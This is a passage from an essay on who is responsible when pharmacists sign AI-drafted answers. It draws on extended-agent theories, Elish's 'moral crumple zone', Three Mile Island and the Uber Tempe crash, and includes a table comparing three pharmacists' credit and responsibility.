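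When a pharmacist signs an AI draft, the hospital seems to treat her as the human part of an extended agent. Koskinen discusses Palermos and Pritchard, who allow such agents only if the human part could respond when something went wrong. Koskinen objects that scientists can meet this condition with an opaque system only when its errors are easy to notice, as when an image classifier labels a seagull a toaster. Clark does not require monitoring, because we don't monitor our own memories either. Koskinen replies that scientists do not accept the hidden workings of someone's mind as the justification for a claim, and want reasons that other people can examine. She concludes that none of the three approaches is satisfactory.

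The pharmacy gives more reason for optimism. Ruth does not need to know how the AI system composed a draft, because she can check it against a drug reference that anyone can open. Koskinen herself sees no problem with opaque AI when people use it only to suggest ideas that they then justify separately. Ruth and Iris use it this way and can answer for what they release. Nora's signature implies that she can too, but she has no reasons to offer. Ruth would be in a similar position to Nora if the AI system produced a risk score that she could not check independently.

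An organisation can also hold someone responsible for a result she could hardly affect. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly protect the technology by absorbing the blame for a failure.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel showed whether a valve had received the signal to close. The operators took it to show that the valve had closed, but the valve had stuck open. Much of the blame fell on the operators, although the panel's design had misled them.

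The operator in Uber's fatal crash in Tempe is a less clear case. She had real control over the car, so it is hard to call her blameless. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. Uber had also supervised its operators poorly, but prosecutors decided in 2019 that the company was not criminally liable.

Whether Nora is a moral crumple zone depends on why she does not read the drafts. If she has two minutes for each draft and spends them on her phone, she deserves much of the blame for the 100 wrong answers. If the hospital gives her 20 seconds, most of the blame belongs to the managers who set that pace, and her signature only makes the blame look like hers. She should still tell them that she cannot do the job in that time.

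We can therefore assess each pharmacist in three ways. Her causal contribution is the difference she made to the answers. Her credit depends on what she achieved through skill, and her responsibility depends on her duties and whether she had the means to carry them out.

| | Ruth | Nora | Iris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts she put right | 90 in 1,000 | None | None |
| What she deserves credit for | Her corrections and her sound approvals | Nothing | Her sound approvals |
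| What she is responsible for | Reviewing with care | Reviewing with care, if she has the time | Reviewing with care |

Ruth also misses 10 of the AI system's errors in every 1,000 drafts. If she checked those drafts properly, she is not to blame for the errors, but she should still help to correct them and explain how she missed them. The AI system cannot take responsibility for the errors it causes, so the rest of the responsibility falls on people who could have changed the result in other ways, such as the supplier who trained the model and the managers who decided to use it for these questions.

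A manager who looked only at the log of corrections might dismiss both Nora and Iris. Dismissing Iris could be reasonable if the AI system makes no mistakes on her questions, but 300 correct drafts in a row are also compatible with a true error rate of about 1%. At that rate, the next 10,000 drafts would contain about 100 errors, and Iris would catch about 90 of them.
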